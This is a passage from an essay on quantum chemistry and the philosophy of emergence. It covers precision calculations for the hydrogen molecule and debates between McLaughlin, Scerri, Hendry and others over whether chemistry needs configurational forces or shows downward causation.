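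In the 1960s theory and experiment briefly disagreed. Gerhard Herzberg and A. Monfils had measured 36,113.0, give or take 0.3. Włodzimierz Kołos and Lutosław Wolniewicz then calculated 36,117.4, which made the bond stronger than the experiment allowed. Pachucki (2016), in *Schrödinger equation solved for the hydrogen molecule with unprecedented accuracy*, notes that Kołos and Wolniewicz had also solved the equation in 1964 with the nuclei free to move. A crude wavefunction could not explain the mismatch, since improving it would have raised the calculated figure further, so either the measurement or the Hamiltonian was wrong. For a few years, someone could have attributed the discrepancy of about one part in 8,000 to an unknown force. Doran and colleagues report that new measurements with a larger spectrograph then raised the experimental value and restored the agreement.

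By 2018 Puchalski and colleagues could calculate the dissociation energy to nine figures. They treated all four particles alike and did not fix the nuclei for the main contributions. Their result breaks down as follows, in inverse centimetres:

| Contribution | Amount |
|---|---|
| Kinetic energy and the six electrical terms | 36,118.797746 |
| Relativity | −0.531216 |
| Quantum electrodynamics, main correction | −0.194910 |
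| Smaller corrections, including the size of the proton | −0.001988 |
| Total | 36,118.069632 |

The simple Hamiltonian accounts for all but 0.002 per cent. Relativity matters slightly because the electrons move fast, and quantum electrodynamics, the full quantum theory of charges and light, corrects Coulomb's law. Physicists had developed both corrections for single atoms before they applied them to molecules. One of the corrections is a sum over pairs of particles that depends on the inverse cube of their distance. Komasa (2025), in *Electron-nucleus Araki-Sucher correction in the hydrogen molecule isotopologues*, calculated the part that comes from electron-nucleus pairs, for all the ways the molecule can vibrate and rotate, and found that it is about 0.00001 inverse centimetres.

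Doran and colleagues' measurement, from October 2026, is 36,118.0696646 ± 0.0000058. It is 0.000033 higher than the calculated value, or about one part in a billion. The calculated value has an uncertainty of 0.000026, so this gap is unremarkable. Most of the calculation's uncertainty comes from one further electrodynamic correction that nobody has yet derived for molecules, and that Puchalski and colleagues estimated from the formula for a hydrogen atom.

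For one long-lived excited state of helium, the calculated and measured energies differ by nine standard deviations, and physicists do not know why. Doran and colleagues hope that molecular hydrogen will help explain the discrepancy, because it also has two electrons. But helium is a single atom, so the cause is unlikely to be a force found only in chemical compounds.

### What pulls the nuclei together

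A binding energy does not by itself say what force acts on each nucleus. The Hellmann-Feynman theorem does. It follows from the variation principle in a few steps. Move one nucleus slightly. The Hamiltonian changes, because some of the distances in it have changed, and the electrons' wavefunction changes too. But the wavefunction already gives the lowest possible energy, and near the lowest point of any smooth curve a small step makes almost no difference. To a first approximation, then, the change in the wavefunction does not affect the energy, and only the change in the Hamiltonian does. The electrons' kinetic terms do not contain the positions of the nuclei. Only the electrical terms do, so the force on nucleus A, counted as positive when it pushes A away from B, is

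F = 1/R² − ∫ ρ cos θ / r² dV

The first term is the repulsion from the other nucleus. The second adds up the attraction of every piece of the electron cloud, where ρ is the cloud's density, r is the distance from A to the piece, and θ is the angle at A between the directions to the piece and to B. The formula contains only Coulomb's law, applied to the other nucleus and the electron cloud.

Electron charge between the nuclei pulls them together strongly. A quarter of an electron's charge at the midpoint would be enough to balance the repulsion between the nuclei, because the midpoint is half as far from each nucleus as the other nucleus is, and halving the distance multiplies the force by four. Charge on the far side of a nucleus pulls it outwards. The atoms bond if the electron cloud has enough charge in the middle, and the bond length is the distance at which the cloud's net pull on the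 nuclei cancels their repulsion. *Impact of the Heitler–London hydrogen molecule paper on chemistry*, written for that paper's fiftieth anniversary, compares several interpretations of the bond and finds this one the most satisfactory.

The theorem takes the Hamiltonian as given, so if the molecule had a configurational energy like W, the formula would contain a third term for the resulting force. The theorem holds only for the exact wavefunction or for certain very good approximations, so applying it to Heitler and London's function gives the wrong force.

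### The dispute over what lowers the energy

The theorem gives the force once we know the electron cloud, but it does not explain why the cloud collects between the nuclei. Chemists still disagree about the reason. In the 1930s the American physicist John Slater thought the electrons gather there because they are close to two nuclei at once, which lowers their potential energy. Hans Hellmann, one of the two people the theorem is named after, thought they spread out because a larger space lowers their kinetic energy.

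A second theorem, the virial theorem, seems to favour Slater. It implies that the potential energy of a molecule at its normal bond length is exactly minus twice its kinetic energy, and the same is true of the separate atoms. When two hydrogen atoms bond and lose 4.75 electronvolts of energy, their kinetic energy must therefore rise by 4.75 while their potential energy falls by 9.50. Hellmann could not reconcile this with his view.

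Klaus Ruedenberg argued in 1962 that comparing only the initial and final states hides what happens in between. Schmidt, Ruedenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a particle of mass m near a nucleus of charge Z, which has a kinetic energy of ½mZ² and a potential energy of −mZ². Doubling the charge of a hydrogen nucleus gives energies of 2 and −4 hartrees. Keeping the charge the same and making the electron four times as heavy gives the same energies. In the first case the energy falls because the nucleus pulls harder, and in the second because the heavier particle has less resistance to being squeezed, so we cannot determine the cause from the final energies alone.

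Ruedenberg therefore divided the formation of the bond into steps. Heitler and London's function can serve as the first step, since its electron clouds keep the size they have in free atoms. With the nuclei 0.87 ångströms apart, its kinetic energy is 4.4 electronvolts lower than that of separate atoms and its potential energy is 1.3 electronvolts higher. At this stage, all the binding comes from the drop in kinetic energy, as Hellmann believed. Then the clouds contract around the nuclei, as Wang found with his factor of 1.166. This greatly lowers the potential energy and raises the kinetic energy above its original value, and the totals then agree with the virial theorem. Schmidt and colleagues extended the analysis to molecules of boron, carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and fluorine, and concluded that the spreading of electron waves over more than one atom drives covalent bonding in all of them.

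Levine and Head-Gordon (2020), in *Clarifying the quantum mechanical origin of the covalent chemical bond*, accepted this for hydrogen but not in general. In several bonds between heavier atoms, including the carbon-carbon bond of ethane and the bond in fluorine, they found that the kinetic energy often rises even in the first step. The exclusion principle limits how much the bonding electrons can overlap with the inner electrons, and this makes the bonding electrons' wavefunctions steeper. In their view, covalent bonds share interference, the effect of the cross term, rather than a fall in kinetic energy.

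The two groups contradict each other about fluorine, but both use the same Hamiltonian and get the right total, and neither suspects that a force is missing. Chemists have some freedom in choosing the intermediate steps because these steps never occur in a real reaction, where the electron clouds begin to adjust as soon as the atoms approach. The answer depends partly on which steps they choose.

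### What chemists can calculate

In 1929 the British physicist Paul Dirac wrote, in *Quantum Mechanics of Many-Electron Systems*, that the laws behind "the whole of chemistry" were completely known, and that the only difficulty was that the resulting equations were "much too complicated to be soluble". He recommended looking for good approximations. This was a bold claim when, as Lennard-Jones wrote that year, only one case, hydrogen, had been worked out quantitatively. Dirac also thought that relativity would not matter for ordinary chemistry, but it does for heavy elements, whose inner electrons move at a sizeable fraction of the speed of light.

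He was right about the difficulty. Suppose we describe a wavefunction by a table of its values on a coarse grid, with ten points for each coordinate. The two electrons of a hydrogen molecule have six coordinates, so the table needs a million numbers. The ten electrons of a water molecule need 10³⁰, and the 64 electrons of silver chloride, Broad's example, need 10¹⁹². Nobody will ever store a table that large, so progress has depended on avoiding it. *Between Accuracy and Manageability* describes how much labour this took before electronic computers, when each gain in accuracy made the calculations longer.

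Chemists today mostly use two families of methods. Coupled-cluster methods start from a simple wavefunction and correct it for the way electrons avoid one another, first in pairs and then in threes. For small molecules of light elements, they usually give energies to within about 0.04 electronvolts, roughly one per cent of the energy of a typical bond. The computing time of the standard version grows as the seventh power of the size of the molecule, so a molecule twice as large takes 128 times as long. Density functional theory replaces the wavefunction with the density of the electron cloud, which depends on only three coordinates however many electrons there are. It can treat thousands of atoms, but nobody knows the exact form of one part of its energy formula, although that part is known to exist. Chemists approximate this part, sometimes with formulas fitted to measurements on molecules,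 and a calculation that uses a fitted formula is no longer deduced from the laws for electrons and nuclei alone.

Both still have difficulty with the breaking of several bonds at once and with compounds of metals such as iron and chromium. *Quantum Field Approaches to Chemical Systems* calls the standard methods highly successful, but finds that they do not offer a single framework that extends from small molecules to large biological ones in realistic surroundings. Quantum computers may eventually help, since they can store superpositions directly. For now, hydrogen is a teaching example for these machines, as in the tutorial by Graves, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2025), *The Electronic Structure of the Hydrogen Molecule*.

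Schmidt and colleagues write that wave mechanics has yielded bonding in every molecule for which anyone has made an accurate enough calculation. How closely the calculations match measurement varies enormously. For hydrogen, physicists have reached agreement to one part in a billion. An error of one per cent is ten million times as large, and there is no comparable test for a protein.

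## Whether the quantum explanation rules out configurational forces

In 1992 McLaughlin argued that the quantum explanation of the bond leaves no reason to believe in fundamental chemical forces. He did not number his steps, but they come to roughly this:

1. If certain kinds of molecule exerted fundamental chemical forces, the correct Hamiltonian for such a molecule would contain an energy term specific to that kind of structure.
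2. Chemists get the right answers about bonds without such terms. They use only kinetic energies, the electrical energies of pairs of particles, and the general laws of quantum mechanics.
3. If the extra terms existed and were large enough to matter, these calculations would give wrong answers.
4. So chemical bonding is no evidence for fundamental chemical forces, and the success of the calculations is evidence against them.

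The conclusion is about evidence. McLaughlin grants that configurational forces are logically compatible with quantum mechanics, and Schrödinger's equation shows why:

Hψ = iħ dψ/dt

Here i is the square root of −1 and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The equation gives the rate at which a state changes for a given Hamiltonian H, but it does not specify what H contains, so a physicist could add a term like W and solve the equation as before. Newton's law also allows additional forces. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, any basic chemical forces would count towards F along with the physical ones.

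Logic alone does not rule out configurational forces, as an example from metaphysics shows. Alexander Bird argued that salt could not fail to dissolve in water, because the laws that salt needs in order to exist also make it dissolve. Chan replies in *Emergentism and the contingent solubility of salt* that a world could have an additional emergent law, of Broad's kind, that stops salt dissolving without changing its constitution. The Hamiltonian for that world would need a term that is zero for a dry crystal and nonzero when the crystal is in water. Nobody thinks our world is like that, because chemists have never needed such a term.

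McLaughlin's wording varies in strength. He says that quantum mechanics and molecular biology make emergentism about chemistry and life "seem enormously implausible". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reduction and Emergence in Chemistry* quotes him as saying that the quantum explanations "suffice to refute" central parts of Broad's view of chemistry. Hilbert and Sartenaer, who dispute his history but do not dispute this verdict, cite a passage in which he calls the doctrine of vital, psychological and social forces "simply false". The four steps support only the first wording, and only for chemistry.

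### A new rule for combining parts

The first premise assumes that anything new about molecules would show up in the Hamiltonian, but it could also show up in the law of composition. If the states of particles combined by one rule in atoms and by another in molecules, molecules would be emergent in Broad's sense even if every term in the Hamiltonian were electrical.

Quantum mechanics did replace the old rule. In Newtonian mechanics the state of two particles is simply the state of the first together with the state of the second. Now take two quantum particles, each of which can be in state a or state b. Their joint state can be any combination

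ψ = c₁ a(1)a(2) + c₂ a(1)b(2) + c₃ b(1)a(2) + c₄ b(1)b(2)

Multiplying a state of one particle by a state of the other always gives numbers that satisfy c₁c₄ = c₂c₃. If the numbers in ψ don't satisfy this equation, ψ is not the product of any two such states, and physicists call the particles entangled.

The spins of two electrons are a good example, because they matter to the bond. Consider these two joint states:

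↑(1)↓(2) − ↓(1)↑(2)

↑(1)↓(2) + ↓(1)↑(2)

In both states, measuring either electron by itself gives "up" half the time, whatever the axis. But measuring both electrons along the same horizontal axis always gives opposite results in the minus state and equal results in the plus state. The difference between the states therefore belongs to the pair and not to either electron taken singly. It also has chemical consequences, since two hydrogen atoms bond in the minus state and repel each other in the plus state.

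This rules out Broad's ideal of Pure Mechanism, from which the physics of 1925 had already departed, but not ordinary mechanism. Ordinary mechanism does not require vector addition, only that a law of composition learned from other wholes also holds in the new one.

The quantum rule passes that test, because physicists found it by studying atoms. Wolfgang Pauli inferred the exclusion principle from atomic spectra in 1925, and in 1926 Werner Heisenberg used plus and minus combinations of the same kind to explain why helium has two separate families of energy levels. A helium atom has one nucleus and two electrons, so it is a simpler whole than a hydrogen molecule. An archangel who had studied helium but never seen a molecule could therefore deduce the bond. It would be odd to count the rule against mechanism merely because it was new to physicists.

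### Entanglement as a kind of emergence

Some philosophers think the quantum explanation does not rule out emergence in chemistry, because entanglement itself looks like emergence. In *How Properties Emerge* (1997), Paul Humphreys proposed that properties of the parts can fuse into a property of the whole and cease to exist separately, and he offered entangled states as an example. Fusion would answer Kim's worry that the powers of a whole are redundant, since the properties of the parts would no longer exist to produce the same effects. Frederick Kronz and Justin Tiehen, in *Emergence and Quantum Mechanics* (2002), developed the idea and then proposed an alternative based on continuing interaction, in which a whole is emergent when its Hamiltonian does not split into a separate one for each part.

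Gambini and colleagues go further, arguing that an entangled system has definite properties that follow neither from the properties of its parts nor from relations among them, and that it also exhibits downward causation. They think philosophers have missed this by taking their picture of objects from classical physics. Gambini and colleagues' own interpretation of quantum mechanics treats a state as a disposition to produce events, such as a dot on a photographic plate. This might allow for downward causation, because a disposition belonging to a pair of electrons produces events that happen to single electrons.

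There is a good case for calling this emergence. Butterfield also uses entanglement as a case in which the properties of the parts do not determine those of the whole, although he rejects top-down causation. In *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Quantum Systems*, Landsman (2018) writes that the emergence of small wholes from their parts "seems a lost cause" in the sense originally intended, but that entanglement might revive it.

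It would revive something different from what the emergentists believed in, because entanglement is not peculiar to compounds or organisms. Two electrons can be entangled anywhere, and even a single hydrogen atom meets Kronz and Tiehen's condition, since the attraction between the electron and the proton does not split into a separate term for each. Morgan wanted something that begins with life, and Broad wanted something that silver chloride has but silver and chlorine lack.

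Entanglement also exerts no force. If two entangled electrons are far apart and no longer interacting, their measurement results are correlated, but nothing one does to the first changes the probabilities for measurements on the second alone. McLaughlin notes in a footnote to his 2024 article that entanglement is not local, but is not an interaction in the physicist's sense. Inside a molecule, entanglement affects where the electrons are likely to be, and so how hard they pull on the nuclei. That pull is still electrical, and entanglement adds no term to the Hamiltonian.

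### What chemists have not deduced

The second premise says that the calculations succeed. Scerri (2024), in *A Commentary on Robin Hendry's Views on Molecular Structure*, writes that molecular structure cannot be strictly derived from quantum mechanics, and he has long argued similarly about the rest of chemistry. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he has two objections to McLaughlin. The first is that chemists already had an adequate theory of the bond in Lewis's shared electron pairs, which quantum mechanics deepened but did not replace. The second is that quantum mechanics has not supplied a complete theory, since it "cannot predict what compounds will actually form".

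The first complaint is historically fair, but Lewis's theory did not explain why sharing electrons holds atoms together, and a chemical force might have explained this.

The second claim is too strong as it stands. Bohr wrongly thought that H₃⁺, a charged molecule with three hydrogen nuclei, was unstable. Theorists later calculated its infrared spectrum before anyone had recorded it, and in 1980 Takeshi Oka found the lines close to where they were expected. But Scerri is right that, for most compounds, chemists find out what forms by making it.

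Scerri's best-known example is the periodic table. Quantum mechanics implies that successive electron shells can hold 2, 8, 18 and 32 electrons, but the rows of the table contain 2, 8, 8, 18, 18, 32 and 32 elements. The third row stops at 8, although the third shell can hold 18, because the outermost electrons of potassium and calcium go into the fourth shell before the third is full. Chemists have a simple rule for the order of filling, but Scerri argues that the lengths of the rows do not follow from quantum mechanics.

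A chemist can nevertheless take potassium by itself, calculate the energy with the last electron in the third or the fourth shell, and find that the fourth gives the lower energy. There is no general derivation that covers the whole table. About twenty elements, including chromium and copper, break the filling rule, so a correct theory should not imply that the rule holds without exception. W. H. Eugen Schwarz, who defends the reduction of chemistry, thinks that quantum mechanics can in principle yield every well-defined numerical property of the elements, and that the difficulty lies with chemical concepts too vague to derive.

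Other critics list what chemists leave out of their calculations. Paul Bogaard's list includes the motion of the nuclei, relativistic effects and the behaviour of protons and neutrons. These all belong to general physics, and including the first two brought the calculation for hydrogen closer to experiment. Scerri adds that quantum mechanics works the same forwards and backwards in time, so it cannot explain why chemical systems change as they do. But Newtonian mechanics has the same symmetry, and physicists do not infer a special force when ice melts in a warm room.

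All of these are failures to deduce, which may occur because chemists cannot solve the equation or because they solve it and get the wrong answer. Only a wrong answer would be evidence that the Hamiltonian lacks a term. Scerri seems to accept a similar distinction, since he objects that Hendry's argument for strong emergence raises a "theoretical rather than ontological issue".

One of his complaints does weaken McLaughlin's argument, however. Approximate methods often draw on experimental data, and chemists seldom work out the size of their errors independently of experiment. Suppose that every double bond between carbon atoms had a configurational energy of 0.1 electronvolts. If a chemist adjusted a formula until it matched molecules containing such bonds, the adjusted constants would include the extra energy without the chemist noticing. The formula would then work well on new molecules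 too. Success with fitted formulas is therefore no evidence for the third premise, and a good part of everyday computational chemistry can't support it. Calculations from first principles still can, but they are most accurate for small molecules.

### From small molecules to large ones

The calculated and measured energies of the hydrogen molecule differ by only four billionths of an electronvolt. Any configurational energy in the molecule would therefore have to be about that size or smaller, unless an error in the calculation or measurement happened to cancel it.

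For other small molecules, the standard methods' error of about 0.04 electronvolts sounds small, but reaction rates depend on energy exponentially. If a hidden term lowered the energy barrier to a reaction by an amount w, the rate would rise by a factor of

e^(w/kT)

where kT, the typical thermal energy, is 0.026 electronvolts at room temperature. With w at 0.04, the reaction would go nearly five times as fast. A force too weak for these calculations to detect could thus make a considerable difference to chemistry.

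Configurational forces are far harder to rule out in proteins. The folded form of a typical protein is more stable than the unfolded form by a few tenths of an electronvolt. In a protein of 2,000 atoms, an error of 0.0005 electronvolts per atom, always in the same direction, would add up to one electronvolt. So no present calculation could rule out a configurational energy large enough to determine whether the protein folds.

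The hydrogen result is strong evidence against a force that operates in all chemical bonds, but weak evidence against one that begins with proteins. An emergentist can still claim that such forces appear only in larger molecules, but this gives up the original case for chemical forces, which rested on simple compounds. Broad's example was silver chloride, which has two elements in equal numbers. If bonding in small molecules needs no special force, the unexplained behaviour of large ones is no longer much reason to expect one, especially since the difficulty of the calculations is a plain alternative explanation for why that behaviour remains unexplained.

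Large systems can also do new things without new forces. Landsman discusses spontaneous symmetry breaking, in which a material settles into one of several equally good states, as a magnet does when it acquires a north pole at one end. Taken at face value, quantum theory rules this out in the lowest-energy state of any finite system, yet real magnets are finite. Landsman argues that a system becomes exponentially more sensitive to tiny asymmetric disturbances as it grows, so a very large but finite one already breaks the symmetry. Someone who had tested only small systems would be surprised by the magnet, but would be wrong to explain it by adding a magnetic term that applies only to large systems.

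In 2024 McLaughlin argued for extending the result without relying on a count of molecules. He was replying to Wilson, who regards the existence of configurational interactions as an open question that future experiments might settle. Drawing on the physicist Sean Carroll, he points out that interactions in quantum field theory are local. Each field responds directly only to the values and rates of change of the other fields at the same point in space and time. The theory could accommodate new particles and forces, but he argues that it could not accommodate an interaction that depends directly on how matter is arranged across a region. The theory covers brains, where gravity is weak and energies are low, though not black holes or the very early universe.

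Locality excludes almost everything that the definition of a configurational force allows. An exception would be an interaction that occurred only where three kinds of particle met at a single point, since it would be local and no pair could produce it. But it would act as readily in a gas as in a cell. The nuclei of a molecule are about an ångström apart, so a force that depends on the molecule's structure has to depend on what happens in different places.

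The extra energy W of the three-particle triangle, as written, conflicts with relativity because it makes the force on particle 1 change the instant particle 3 moves. Coulomb's law in its simple form has the same fault, which physicists corrected by having each charge produce a field that carries its influence outwards no faster than light. That correction would not preserve W, because if each particle produced the new field by itself, a second particle would ordinarily feel it, and there would be a force between pairs. McLaughlin himself earlier suggested a field that stays at zero until its particle joins the right configuration, but such a field would have to respond directly to the positions of particles elsewhere.

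Wilson could answer that physicists have tested field theory mostly on a few particles at a time, where configurational forces would be absent. That is true, and it keeps the question empirical. But she would have to give up locality, a basic feature of field theory, whereas in the older quantum mechanics an emergentist only had to add a term to the Hamiltonian. Having to give up locality seems a better reason to doubt that proteins have configurational forces than any number of successful calculations on small molecules.

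### What a measurement would have to show

A chemist looking for a configurational term could adapt the triangle experiment. For three atoms, the part of the energy that pairs do not account for is

Δ = E(123) − E(12) − E(13) − E(23) + E(1) + E(2) + E(3)

where E(12) is the energy of atoms 1 and 2 without the third, and so on. If the energy came only from single atoms and pairs of atoms, Δ would be zero. In real molecules ordinary electrical forces usually make it nonzero, so the evidence would be a difference between the measured Δ and the value calculated from the electrical terms, larger than the errors in both.

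Even if a discrepancy between the calculated and measured energies remained, a chemist would first suspect an ordinary error, like the one behind the 1960s mismatch over hydrogen. One check is to replace hydrogen with deuterium, which roughly doubles the mass of the nucleus and leaves its charge unchanged. An energy that depends only on where the particles are should stay almost the same, while an error in the treatment of nuclear motion should change with the mass. A real configurational term would also shift the molecule's bond lengths and vibration frequencies, and one formula would have to fit all the shifts. The discrepancy would also have to disappear when the same atoms were arranged differently. If it instead grew with the number of electrons, it would more likely be a missing correction to the physics of single particles or pairs.

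A residue that survived all this would show that there is a new interaction, but not what kind of force it is. McLaughlin raises this problem for Wilson's suggestion that free decisions involve a fundamental power of their own. He asks why, if particles in a brain did interact in a way that particles in ice do not, that should be a force of will and not a physical force that only this configuration exerts.

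## Whether the shapes of molecules bring configurational forces back

Chemistry could offer evidence for emergence other than unexplained energies. The philosopher Robin Hendry thinks the shapes of ordinary molecules support emergence at least as well as they support reduction. His standard example is a pair of isomers.

Ethanol, the alcohol in wine, and dimethyl ether, a propellant in spray cans, each have molecules with two carbon atoms, six hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom. In ethanol (CH₃CH₂OH) the oxygen is bonded to a carbon and a hydrogen, and in dimethyl ether (CH₃OCH₃) it is bonded to both carbons. Ethanol boils at 78 °C and dimethyl ether at −24 °C.

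The full Hamiltonian for these atoms has a kinetic term for each of the 9 nuclei and 26 electrons, and an electrical term for each of the 595 pairs of these particles. Like the Hamiltonian for hydrogen, it does not specify which atoms bond to which, so it is the same for both substances. It is therefore not obvious how quantum mechanics can explain the difference between them.

### Structure put in by hand

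A chemist calculating the properties of ethanol usually starts with the nuclei placed roughly where experiments have already located them, rather than with 35 particles in no particular arrangement, and then finds the lowest energy of the electrons.

In the 1970s the quantum chemists Guy Woolley and Brian Sutcliffe objected that this assumes what it ought to explain. *Reframing the Reduction-Emergence Debate around Chemistry* quotes Woolley's 1978 complaint that, starting from an isolated collection of electrons and nuclei, "one cannot even calculate the most important parameters in chemistry", the ones that describe structure. Woolley and Sutcliffe concluded that a molecule's shape is not an intrinsic property, meaning one it has regardless of its surroundings.

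The Swiss chemist Hans Primas also denied that shape is intrinsic, and thought that such properties arise from how we interact with a molecule. According to Franklin and Seifert, in *The Problem of Molecular Structure Just Is The Measurement Problem*, he thought structure has to be added by hand because quantum mechanics is incomplete or false.

### Hendry's case for downward causation

Hendry calls the full Hamiltonian "resultant", because it comes entirely from the particles and their pair interactions. He calls the one that chemists actually use, with a structure already assumed, "configurational". Hendry, in *Prospects for Strong Emergence in Chemistry*, and in several earlier papers argues roughly as follows:

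1. If physics alone determined what happens in a molecule, the resultant Hamiltonian would determine its structure.
2. The resultant Hamiltonian is the same for ethanol and dimethyl ether, so it does not determine which structure a molecule has.
3. It also treats all directions alike, because the electrical force does. Its solutions should therefore be spherically symmetrical, but real molecules are not.
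4. The explanations that succeed use configurational Hamiltonians, which assume the structure.
5. So the success of quantum chemistry is no evidence that the resultant Hamiltonian determines everything. It fits at least as well with the view that a molecule's structure constrains its electrons and nuclei.

On the second view, the particles in a molecule behave differently from how they would if only the more basic laws governed them. Hendry finds this idea of downward causation in Broad. In *Chemistry and the completeness of physics* (2003), he argued that the Hamiltonians chemists use to explain spectra fit Broad's account better than the physicalist account.

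The argument is a serious challenge to McLaughlin, who relies on the fact that chemists get the right answers without special terms. Hendry replies that, for most molecules, they get those answers only after supplying the arrangement themselves. He mentions the Woodward-Hoffmann rules, which predict the course of certain reactions and came from simplified models that treated parts of the molecule classically. John Slater wanted every such simplification to be justifiable by the exact theory, but Hendry thinks chemists have rarely met that standard. He points out that a reductionist who dismissed the models as ad hoc would lose much of the evidence that quantum mechanics explains chemistry.

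He also denies that the problem is only a lack of computing power. In a 2010 remark quoted by Seifert (2020) in *The strong emergence of molecular structure*, he wrote that molecular structures "are not there to begin with" in the full equation. If so, even Broad's archangel, which can calculate without limit, could not find them there.

Hendry accepts that molecules obey the laws of quantum mechanics. He compares these laws to thermodynamics, which holds everywhere but explains little until it is combined with other information about a system. On his view, the quantum laws allow several outcomes, and the molecule's structure determines which one occurs. This conflicts with the causal closure of physics, the thesis that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. Hendry accepts the conflict and argues that if there were good evidence for closure anywhere, one would expect to find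 it in chemistry. He claims only that the emergentist interpretation is no worse supported than reductionism, and says he is not committed to it.

### How the Born-Oppenheimer approximation works

Whether chemists really put structure in by hand depends on what the Born-Oppenheimer approximation involves. Let X stand for the positions of all the nuclei and x for those of all the electrons. The Hamiltonian is

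H = T_N + T_e + V

where T_N is the kinetic energy of the nuclei, T_e that of the electrons, and V the sum of the electrical terms. Huggett and colleagues set out the modern version of the method, which has five steps.

1. Choose an arrangement X and find the energy levels that electrons would have around charges fixed there:

   (T_e + V(X)) ψ_a(X; x) = λ_a(X) ψ_a(X; x)

   The label a numbers the levels, with 1 for the lowest.

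2. Repeat this for every other arrangement. Each level λ_a(X) then becomes a potential energy surface, which gives an energy for each arrangement of the nuclei. For hydrogen, the surface is just the curve of energy against distance. For C₂H₆O it depends on 21 numbers, since nine nuclei have 27 coordinates and six of these only give the position and orientation of the whole molecule.

3. Write the wavefunction of the whole molecule as a sum:

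   Ψ(X, x) = θ₁(X) ψ₁(X; x) + θ₂(X) ψ₂(X; x) + …

   Nothing is approximate yet, although the energies at which the molecule falls apart need more careful mathematics.

4. Keep only one term. This is reasonable if the surfaces are much further apart in energy than the kinetic energy of the nuclei. If two terms both contributed substantially to a state of definite energy, the nuclei's kinetic energy would have to make up the difference between the surfaces, and it is far too small.

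5. Ignore the rate at which the electrons' wavefunction changes as the nuclei move, because that rate is also small. What remains is an equation for the nuclei:

   (T_N + λ₁(X)) θ₁(X) = E θ₁(X)

The nuclei therefore have a wavefunction of their own, θ₁, and the surface acts as their potential energy.

Max Born and Robert Oppenheimer's original paper of 1927 took a different route to much the same result. They expanded the energy in powers of

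κ = (m/M)^(1/4) ≈ 0.15

where m is the mass of an electron and M that of a proton or neutron. The fourth root appears because κ is roughly the ratio between the distance a nucleus vibrates and the length of a bond. The energy of vibration is about κ², or 2 per cent, of the electrons' energy, and the energy of rotation about κ⁴, or 0.05 per cent. Mixing between the surfaces enters only beyond the fourth power. Where two surfaces meet or come close, as they do in many reactions set off by light, the method fails and chemists have to keep more than one term.

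### Two isomers on one surface

A stable structure is a minimum of the lowest surface, an arrangement of the nuclei in which any small displacement raises the energy. The surface for C₂H₆O has one minimum for ethanol and another, about half an electronvolt higher, for dimethyl ether. To get from one to the other, the nuclei must pass through arrangements with broken bonds, whose energies are several electronvolts higher. Thermal energy at room temperature is less than a hundredth of that, so neither substance turns into the other.

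Both minima lie on the same surface, which comes from a single Hamiltonian. A chemist who calculated the energy of every arrangement would find them both without knowing that either substance existed. Nobody does this, because even ten values for each of the 21 coordinates would give 10²¹ arrangements. Chemists start near a known structure to save labour, or run programs that search for minima from random starting points. Seifert makes a similar reply to Hendry. Knowledge of chemistry tells the chemist which arrangements are worth trying, but in principle one could try them all.

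The "configurational" Hamiltonian is therefore less like a configurational force than its name suggests. It has the same electrical terms as the resultant Hamiltonian, with numbers in place of the nuclear positions, and no term like the W of the three-particle triangle.

The potential energy surface also shows why structure is partly a matter of degree. In ethane (C₂H₆), the two CH₃ groups can turn about the bond between the carbon atoms. The energy is lowest when the hydrogens at one end are offset from those at the other, which happens three times in each full turn. The barriers between these positions are so low that the groups turn rapidly at room temperature, and chemists treat all the positions as one substance. Hendry (2020) uses ethane in *Structure, scale and emergence* to argue that structures exist only at certain scales of time and energy, and that two distinct possibilities may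 become one at a higher energy. This seems right, and the surface shows it without our having to assume any new causal power.

### Same Hamiltonian, different states

The shared Hamiltonian is not a problem, because a Hamiltonian, like any law of motion, does not determine by itself which molecule is in the bottle. Two solar systems with identical suns and planets can have quite different orbits because the planets started in different places, and astronomers do not need an extra force to explain the difference.

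Hendry himself uses the example of the planets: a theory of everything, in his sense, would determine a system's future from its present state alone, as Newton's laws do for the solar system. By that standard, the Hamiltonian that ethanol and dimethyl ether share leaves no gap in quantum mechanics. The two molecules have different wavefunctions, and Schrödinger's equation determines a molecule's later wavefunction from its present one. Which molecule a chemist has depends on how it was made. Yeast converts sugar into ethanol, for example, and the atoms then stay near ethanol's energy minimum.

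Seifert's first challenge to Hendry is that the same difficulty also affects his account of emergence. That account requires supervenience, so molecules cannot differ chemically without also differing quantum-mechanically. If the resultant Hamiltonian gives the complete quantum description, ethanol and dimethyl ether differ chemically but not quantum-mechanically, and supervenience fails. Hendry could answer that they have different wavefunctions. But then the difference in structure already exists at the level of electrons and nuclei, and he can no longer say that structures are not there to begin with.

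Her second challenge is that Hendry does not make clear why assuming the positions of the nuclei should support emergence. He might mean that the assumption cannot be derived from quantum mechanics, that it comes from chemistry, or that it is ad hoc. Seifert thinks the first version is the strongest, but that it leads to the unsolved question of how to interpret superpositions. She answers the second by pointing out that the assumption is about nuclei, which are physical objects, and that a given set of nuclear positions is compatible with several states of the electrons, so assuming it does not assume a complete structure. She answers the third by noting that physicists often borrow assumptions from elsewhere and still make successful new predictions.

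The third challenge, about causation, is that even if a molecule's quantum state did not determine its later state, it would not follow that its structure does. Many different states of the electrons and nuclei share one chemical structure, so the structure alone cannot determine exactly what the particles do next. This standard is too strict for Hendry's claim, because downward causation requires only that structure makes some difference that the other factors do not. In the three-particle triangle, the arrangement contributes a force of 0.54 and the pairs contribute the rest, so the arrangement influences the motion even though it does not fix it by itself.

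### Shape without fixed nuclei

Hendry's argument from symmetry is harder to answer with the example of the planets, because it concerns the lowest-energy state. An isolated molecule in that state has no preferred direction, but it can still have a shape. In a hydrogen molecule, for example, the bond is equally likely to point in any direction, so the nuclei form a spherical cloud, but the distance between them is almost always close to 0.74 ångströms. The wavefunction contains the positions of the nuclei relative to each other, even though it does not fix the molecule's orientation.

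The French chemists Pierre Claverie and Simon Diner made this point in 1980. They wrote that if one measured the positions of all the nuclei in a molecule at one instant, some relative arrangements would be more probable than others, and the most probable would give the molecule an underlying structure. In 2024, Lucas Lang and three co-authors did such a calculation for D₃⁺, the deuterium version of the charged molecule that Bohr thought unstable. They treated electrons and nuclei alike throughout, without assuming a structure in advance, and obtained from the full wavefunction the same triangle that experiments and the Born-Oppenheimer approximation give. But D₃⁺ has only three nuclei and, unlike ethanol, no rival isomer, so the calculation addresses the worry about symmetry more directly than the worry about isomers.

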